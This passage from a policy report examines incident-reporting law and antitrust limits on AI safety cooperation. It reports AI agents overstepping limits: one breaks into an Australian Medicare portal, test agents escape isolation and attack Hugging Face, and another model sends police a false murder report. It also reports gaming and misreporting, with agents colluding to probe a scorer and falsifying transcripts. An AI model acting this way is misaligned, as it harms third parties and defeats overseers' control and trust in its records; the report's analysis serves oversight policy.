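Kesari acknowledges that Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, using another method, found no reduction in breaches or identity theft. The number of breaches is a poor measure because the laws themselves revealed more of them, but that does not explain the result for identity theft. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled", which seems right. If the laws did help, Kesari's estimates suggest that notifying a regulator as well as the victims is worthwhile.

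### Notice to investors

A notice to investors has a different purpose, which is to let them price the company's shares correctly. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. A company may not delay that decision unreasonably, but it still has some control over its deadline.

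Criminals can also use the rule to threaten companies. In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

The SEC's best-known cyber case relied on older fraud law. In 2020 Russian hackers hid a back door in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds had told investors after the attack. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a statement on the company's website had misrepresented its security for years. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

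In October 2024, four companies breached by the same hackers (Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast) agreed to pay penalties of about $7 million in total for playing down the breaches. Unisys had described the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it knew of two.

If Anthropic lists its shares, the four-day rule would apply to it too. But the rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems and data, so it normally wouldn't cover an AI agent breaking into someone else's systems.

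### Notice to government

Governments want to know about an attack early enough to warn the next target. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers hospitals, power companies, cloud providers and other important organisations, therefore splits the report into stages. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. It does not have to understand the attack before sending the early warning. EU countries had until October 2024 to write these rules into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission was still warning 19 of them to finish.

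The United States has been slower. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty starts only after the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, finalizes the detailed rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finalizing it, and moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

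The 2022 law protects firms in return for reporting. The public cannot obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law, and regulators cannot punish a firm on the basis of the report alone. These protections address the fear of punishment that kept firms from sharing useful intelligence under the earlier voluntary programme.

### How Uber's security chief was convicted

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had testified to the agency ten days before. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and they signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

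Uber disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive, and paid the states $148 million in 2018. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan's crime was deceiving investigators, which is much more serious than missing a notification deadline. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who hid an incident from the FTC's current investigation could also be charged with obstruction. Sullivan's second charge, concealing a felony, might be harder to bring. Uber's hackers had committed a felony, but there may be no crime to conceal if an AI agent breaks into a server without anyone intending it.

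### What a public investigation found at Microsoft

A company's report contains what the company knows and is willing to say. From 2022 the United States also had a Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and private experts. Its job was to investigate major incidents and publish the lessons, much as accident investigators do for air crashes.

In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board reported on how hackers linked to China had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers forged credentials with a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that the company should have retired. The State Department discovered the intrusion, partly because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs. The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

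The board also got Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. By November it had admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. A reporting deadline would not have achieved this, since Microsoft had already made its report.

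A month after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, Microsoft tied part of its executives' pay to security. It had begun a large security programme before the report, so the board deserves only some of the credit. The board could not force anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies.

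### What AI developers must report

The table compares the duties that apply, or may soon apply, to AI developers. The revenue comparison in the section on European fines shows how small the state penalties are.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law; yearly anonymised summary | Up to $1 million |
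| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
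| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Safety incidents at developers above 10²⁶ operations | Unsettled | Federal government | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Federal instruction of October 2026 | Incidents with out-of-control agents | Immediately | Federal authorities | Not stated | Unspecified "consequences" |

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would widen its reporting duty, as Lau and colleagues note.

The federal instruction came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Six days later, it told AI companies to report such incidents immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models sent Philadelphia's police a false murder report in July, and that the company had taken more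 than two months to tell the police.

The task force called reporting a national-security duty and said it was not voluntary. But the announcement set no penalty and gave no way to check compliance, as UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out. A week later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that the first instruction had little legal force. The task force has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations.

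Companies may obey anyway, because the same officials can act against them in other ways. FTC chairman Ferguson, whose agency is investigating two of the companies, helps lead the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That risk could also make companies cautious about what they write, since the instruction offers them none of the protection in the 2022 law on critical infrastructure.

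### The Medicare test

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health-insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

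OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

Ordinary breach laws would have required nothing from OpenAI, because they apply to the organisation that held the data and mostly concern personal information. In the table, the deadlines under the newer rules run from 12 August, as if each rule had been in force and had covered the incident.

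| Rule | Would it have covered the incident? | Report due | Who would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, as the agent injured nobody | 27 August | California's emergency office |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reason; also not yet in force | 15 August | New York's new office |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
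| Federal instruction | Yes, but it came two months later | 12 August | The US government |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. A recipient such as California's emergency office could have passed on the warning, but reporting to it is an indirect way to get a server in Canberra repaired.

NIS2 would not have helped much either, even if the portal had been European. The agency that ran the portal would have had the duty to report, but it could not report an intrusion it had not noticed. Its 24-hour deadline would have started running on 11 September at the earliest, when staff read OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

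The gap between June and August is a separate problem. Every deadline in the table starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that seldom reads its logs can go months without reporting an incident and still comply with the law. To shorten that gap, a rule would have to require developers to monitor agents as they run, or to review the logs within a set time.

The four-week delay after 12 August is easier to prevent. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The staged reports in NIS2 remove that reason for waiting. An AI rule could require a two-sentence warning within 24 hours to the organisation whose system the agent entered, with a copy to its country's cybersecurity agency.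 The agency's staff can recognise a serious warning that people at the organisation might treat as one tip among many.

Such a rule would need a threshold, because agents visit enormous numbers of websites and Kesari's result on harmless breaches is a reason not to require a report of every odd request. Running commands on a server without permission seems a sensible place to set it. The Medicare agent would have crossed that threshold without harming any patients. A regulator would want to learn from such a near miss, but California's SB 53 lets a developer keep it private because the law only requires reports of incidents involving death, injury or a link to catastrophe.

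### One rule or fifty?

The states' power to write AI rules has been in dispute since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Supporters and opponents of state AI laws can both cite the history of breach notification.

Defenders of state laws can point out that California acted in 2002 and that Congress still hasn't passed a general breach law. If the states had waited for Congress, most Americans might never have received a notice. States also kept improving their laws, and they added the provisions that seem to have worked best, such as notice to a regulator, later. A federal law that copied only the basic duty and overrode the rest of state law could have removed those provisions. Kesari therefore recommends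 floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan's November outline takes the same approach.

Supporters of a single national rule can reply that Alabama adopted a breach-reporting law 16 years after California did. A company that loses data on customers in forty states has to follow forty laws, because the law that applies depends on where each customer lives. If Greenwood and Vaaler are right, the state laws produced no measurable benefit. They think a federal law would do better.

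Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade association CCIA estimates that overriding differing state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, and incident reports are among the least expensive duties to repeat for each state. If a developer had 80 incidents a year and ten states each required a form for every one, a few employees could fill in all 800.

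The better argument for a federal rule is that someone has to act on the reports, and a state office cannot easily warn a foreign government or notice that AI agents from two developers have used the same flaw in different states. Congress could create one form that goes to a federal agency and to every state that asks for it, while still letting states require reports of incidents that the federal rule doesn't cover.

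## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from cooperating on safety?

Antitrust law generally lets competitors warn each other about threats, so AI developers do not need a regulator to relay every warning. It also lets them agree on how to test their products. It probably forbids them to agree on a limit to training, however good their reasons. The legality of many other forms of cooperation is less clear, and fear of a lawsuit may deter companies from agreements that a court would have allowed.

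### How courts judge agreements among competitors

The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or produce less are illegal *per se*, which means the court will not consider the companies' reasons. The law treats them this way because they almost always hurt customers. Most other agreements fall under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the companies can reply that it also helped competition. The court then asks whether a milder restraint would have brought the same benefit.

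A restraint can also be lawful if a legitimate joint project needs it. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. Suppose two bakeries set up a laboratory to test flour for mould and agree that neither will use a delivery until the laboratory has cleared it. The agreement delays some bread, but the tests would be pointless without it. The laboratory would not justify a further agreement to bake less bread every August, because the testing doesn't depend on it.

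Safety alone is a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that cooperate on safety therefore have to argue that their agreement helps competition, for example because customers will buy more of a product they trust.

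EU law bans agreements that aim to restrict competition or have that effect, and the treaty expressly includes agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. An agreement can still be legal if the companies prove that it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market.

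### Precedents for and against cooperation

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to tell competitors about hacking threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. According to Mondaq, the information to be shared was technical data, such as the signature of a malicious program, and not prices, costs or business plans.

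The statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they share data on cyber threats, or help each other counter them, for a cybersecurity purpose. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act may have changed little about what was legal, but made it far clearer what was.

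However, the 2015 Act is temporary. It lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it for a short period. In June 2026 a long-term renewal was still stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call. A company that wants to rely on the Act needs to check that it is still in force.

Two cases against carmakers show how cooperation can go wrong. In the 1950s the main American carmakers agreed to research pollution controls together and share their patents for free. The Justice Department sued them and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing over cleaner cars and had agreed to install new devices only on a date that suited them all. The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything and promised not to agree on such delays. The settlement's effect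 is hard to judge because Congress ordered much larger cuts in emissions a year later.

The European case concerned diesel cars, which can clean their exhaust with a urea solution from a small tank. Between 2009 and 2014 Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler discussed tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills. They assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and common quality standards for the fluid.

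A pacing agreement, in which AI developers limit how fast they build or release more capable models, would hold back a technology that may endanger the public. This is an important moral difference from the carmaker cases, where the companies held back a technology that protected the public. But a court looks first at what the companies agreed to restrict, and both carmaker cases began with joint technical work that seemed useful.

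### The request for a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight divides his plan into three steps. The first is to place outside evaluators inside each company, which requires no agreement with competitors. The second is coordination among developers in democratic countries, and the third extends that coordination to other governments.

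The second step raises the antitrust problem. Developers might agree, for example, that a model able to break into computers by itself must pass certain tests before anyone develops it further. They might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

An antitrust waiver that let AI developers discuss safety would be much narrower than one that let them agree to limit training. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about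 safety, according to The Indian Express.

"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel, according to the French technology site Clubic.

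Antitrust officials were more encouraging about cooperation than about exemptions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

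Whether Ferguson's objection applies depends on what the developers agree to do. Sharing a warning about a hacker keeps nobody out of the market, unless the developers withhold it from newcomers. A limit on training might, depending on its design. For example, if the leading developer trains its best model with eight units of computing power and a newcomer uses two, a fixed ceiling of eight would let the newcomer catch up in two years by doubling each year. If everyone instead agrees to no more than double each year, the newcomer can never overtake the leader as long as the leader keeps doubling, so a leader that wanted to keep competitors out would prefer this limit.

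### Is the law really what stops them?

Some evidence suggests that antitrust law has deterred cooperation. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. He said they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security reports that AI developers' employees often privately blame company lawyers for the lack of cooperation.

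These accounts come from people who want the law to change. The Just Security article is by people who advised the sponsors of a bill that would create an exemption. Lehane's remarks suggest that the largest companies can talk to each other when they want to. Developers also have commercial reasons not to tell competitors about their failures. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said it would deprive companies of "the excuse for staying silent".

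But a company can reasonably fear an investigation even if it expects to win. Clubic points out that an inquiry into a slowdown could last for years and force developers to hand over millions of pages. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers made matters worse by calling their plan a slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety procedures that would result in slower releases. His advice helps only if the procedures are real, because a court can examine what an agreement does, whatever the developers call it.

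### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. They presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google supports it, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

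The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious dangers, such as biological weapons, stolen models and AI that escapes human control. The most important part of the bill, which the senators' announcement leaves out, would also permit pacing agreements, in which companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those dangers.

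Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they began an agreed delay. If somebody sued, they would have to prove that they had acted almost exclusively for safety. These are useful safeguards, but they have gaps:

- The companies need only give notice. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long a delay may last.
- The department may not publish the notice, so a start-up or customer that the delay harmed might never learn of it.
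- The bill says that it does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but this applies only to the exchange of information. Companies that used a delay to raise prices should still fail the test of purpose. That would be hard to establish if the delay was both safer and more profitable.
- Once the companies have proved their purpose, the department can stop them only by showing that the agreement would probably make AI more dangerous overall. Harm to competition would not be enough, however large.

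An earlier House version was stricter. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have required companies to notify the FTC as well, and would have let either agency ask a court to stop conduct it believed was unreasonably anticompetitive. This would have given companies less certainty but better protected against the moat that Ferguson fears.

The proposal could still become law through the annual defence bill. Schiff and Banks filed a version as an amendment to the Senate's bill on 13 July so that senators could take it up once debate began (Congressional Record, 2026). Gold (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

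The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late November lawmakers still hoped to pass a final text by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If they leave out the exemption and do not pass it separately, its sponsors will have to start again in January.

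### Five agreements, from the safest to the riskiest

Sharing data on threats carries the least risk. The 2014 statement covers sharing data about hackers, as does the 2015 Act while it is in force. Both are less helpful against distillation, because the attacker may be a paying customer who asks many questions. To spot the pattern, developers may have to compare commercially sensitive details of customers' accounts. One developer can probably tell another that an account looks suspicious, but if they all agree to refuse the same customer, a court may treat that as a boycott.

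Agreeing on common test methods is nearly as safe, because courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason. The Commission's acceptance of the standard filler neck is a helpful European precedent. The main danger is a standard that shuts out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic pipes out of an American fire-safety code. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them in 1988. An AI test that costs $5 million per model could exclude small developers without anyone intending it. It is uncertain how much say those developers would need in designing the test.

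An AI incident report can reveal more than a cyber-threat signature does. A useful report may describe an unreleased model, how the developer trained it and when the developer planned to sell it. The 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, from the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, applies to such reports only by analogy, except where they contain ordinary cyber-threat data. Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by sending their reports to an independent body that removes the commercial details.

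American agencies used to describe a safe way for health-care providers to exchange price and cost data, and other industries also followed it. A third party had to manage the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023. It would have suited AI badly, because there are few leading developers and a warning about an escaped agent is of little use after three months. Developers also cannot be sure how much technical detail they may share before it counts as a business plan.

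A joint release threshold is considerably riskier. For example, developers might agree not to release any model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon unless it has certain safeguards. The European carmaker case is relevant but differs because the carmakers agreed not to exceed a minimum, while these developers would set a minimum and remain free to exceed it. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement *not* to adopt safety measures would be the more obvious violation.

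The developers would probably argue that the threshold was an ancillary part of a joint safety programme. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. That might answer the engineers' ruling, since a disaster could lead governments to shut down much of the industry. A court would still want evidence that the danger was real and that the threshold reduced it. The agreement would be easier to defend if developers published the threshold, let each company decide how to meet it and, given the 1969 case, fixed no common release dates.

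An agreement among developers to limit training is the hardest kind to defend, because it looks like an agreement to produce less. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a plain restriction of output. In Europe, the EU treaty's ban on agreements that limit technical development or investment describes a training limit almost exactly.

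Developers could reply that a training run is not a product, and that courts should not condemn a new kind of agreement before they have experience with it. The Supreme Court has reserved *per se* treatment for familiar kinds of restraint. But even under the rule of reason, the developers would have to explain how the limit helped competition, and wanting more time for safety research would not be enough. Each developer is free to slow down alone, but Alford thinks they want an exemption because none of them wants to slow down while the others do not.

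### How developers could get more certainty

There are four main ways to reduce the legal risk, and none of them is free.

| Route | What it would settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Whether the Justice Department intends to challenge one particular plan | Often takes months; others can still sue |
| Agency guidance | How federal agencies would treat common kinds of cooperation | Others can still sue; later officials can withdraw it |
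| Statute | Whether the conduct is legal, including in private lawsuits | Slow to pass and to correct; may protect harmful agreements |
| Government-led standard | What each developer must do, with no need for an agreement | Needs an expert regulator; may burden newcomers |

A business review letter suits a definite plan, such as an incident-reporting centre with written rules. The delay is partly within the agencies' control. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and they could make the same promise for AI safety. The FTC also offers advisory opinions, but OpenAI and Anthropic may not want to describe their safety problems to an agency that is already investigating them.

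Guidance would help smaller developers most, because they cannot afford a legal review of every conversation. In late 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors. They were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and Woodward's department was considering guidance on AI safety in September.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the unnamed antitrust experts preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue against letting agencies accept less competition in exchange for safety. If that reading of the case is right, guidance can clarify the rules for sharing information but cannot make an agreement to limit training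 legal.

Only a statute could reliably protect a training limit that developers agreed among themselves, and that statute should have stronger safeguards than the Banks–Schiff bill. Congress could require the Justice Department to approve each agreement, publish a summary and set an end date. Waiting for approval would slow down an urgent pause, so the law could let developers pause for a few weeks just by notifying the department, and require approval for anything longer.

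A government-led standard avoids the antitrust problem of competitors agreeing with each other, because each company owes its duty to the government. Developers may also lobby together for such a standard, since American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government. The proposed FRONTIER Act would set such duties. According to Saxena, Representative Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and saw a chance of a floor vote in December.

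The White House accord is not a substitute for legal protection. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Justice Department is unlikely to sue them for attending meetings that the president asked for. But in 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and held that federal officials' informal approval was no defence. A private plaintiff or a state could cite that ruling against AI developers if their meetings led to an agreement to delay models.

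If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to limit training and the limit affected customers in Europe, the European Commission could investigate them even if Congress had exempted the agreement from American antitrust law. To avoid that risk, they would need separate assurance from the Commission before they began.

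## How do AI developers differ from the firms in these cases?

AI developers replace their products much faster than the firms in the earlier cases did, and their systems can harm people outside the company before anyone has bought them. Both differences are reasons to doubt remedies that arrive after years of litigation, but much weaker reasons to doubt inspections, early orders and duties that bind a whole company.

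### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research group, combines models' scores on many tests into one index, because the best models eventually reach the maximum score on any single test. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would change about 28 times in the 3.8 years that the Google Search case took to reach a ruling on liability.

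These figures exaggerate the turnover among companies, because one firm's new model can replace its old one. The gap between a new model and the one it replaces can also be too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored half a point more than its GPT-5 had two months earlier, but the confidence interval for each was at least nine points wide.

Even so, the turnover weakens the argument for breaking up a developer for having the best model. Meta won its case because its market had changed by the time of the trial, and an AI developer could lose its technical lead before it answered the complaint.

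But a company can keep its market power after losing its technical lead. Chatbots running on OpenAI's models still dominated the market almost a year after GPT-4 lost its long lead. The findings on exclusive contracts and defaults therefore still apply, because an agreement with a phone maker or a cloud company can outlast many models. An order can also outlast many models if it binds the company instead of naming a product, as the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook does.

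### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI developer can cause damage with a model it hasn't released. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, the damage came from a test, and mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release (*Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). By contrast, a monopolist has to sell a product before it can overcharge for it, and most of the privacy violations in the earlier cases involved people using a service.

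OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. But the agents could all install software from the same internal service, and they found ways to leave messages there and to reach the internet through it.

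Some of the tasks were impossible because the makers of the test had unknowingly included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

The agents tried to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

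They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden data, but believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

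Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI says its own security alert came on 19 July and that it made the connection the next day. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which on either account knew of it first.

The incident weakens any precedent that depends on a sale or a release. A safety certificate for products on the market would not have covered this model, and deception law hardly applies to it. The precedents on careless security apply better, since the FTC's case against Wyndham was about how the company ran its own systems. Microsoft's technical committee is also a better precedent, because it did not have to wait for a product before acting. Privacy law offers a partial precedent, because Ireland's regulator got Meta to postpone its AI training before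 the training began.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Fines and damages work best when money can put the victim back where it was. Money could repair most of the known harm to Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI could easily pay for this work.

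Some harm in the earlier cases was irreversible. Foundem closed before the European Commission ruled against Google, and nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. With AI, the harm could be larger and a dangerous product can spread more easily. An engineered pandemic could have more victims than any developer could compensate, and a court can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

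Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a regulator took six months to order a dangerous closed model off the market, open models of similar ability might already have been available for two months. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's index measures general ability, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly.

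Banning open models would also have drawbacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Fines and late deletion orders do little against the worst harms, and quick orders look more valuable. Italy's order against ChatGPT came ten days after the fault that prompted it, but nobody has shown that regulators could act as quickly on a less visible danger.

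### What regulators can measure

The dangers of AI are harder to measure than the harms in these cases. In the ad tech case, the government's expert could estimate how much Google's commission would fall without one of its auction rules. After a card theft, investigators could count the stolen records. In either case, the two sides might still dispute the cause. But AI researchers disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous ability, and the tests soon become outdated, as security certificates did.

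The July test also shows that a low score can be misleading. Failing an impossible task did not show that an agent was bad at hacking, and agents that were failing such tasks went on to break into a real company.

Even the records of a test may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked, making it look as if the agents had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it is still a problem for the FTC chairman's view that audit trails show what really happened. Unlike Google's search engine, which did not edit evidence even if managers might delete an email, AI agents can alter the records an inspector relies on. The inspector would need logs that the agents cannot access.

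The earlier findings about auditors apply even more strongly here. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked at more than a thousand transcripts. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

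METR has called for independent investigations that would go further. They would establish whether a developer's training had rewarded the behaviour and whether its planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. An investigator would need legal powers to see the training records without the developer's consent.

### Developers that ask for rules

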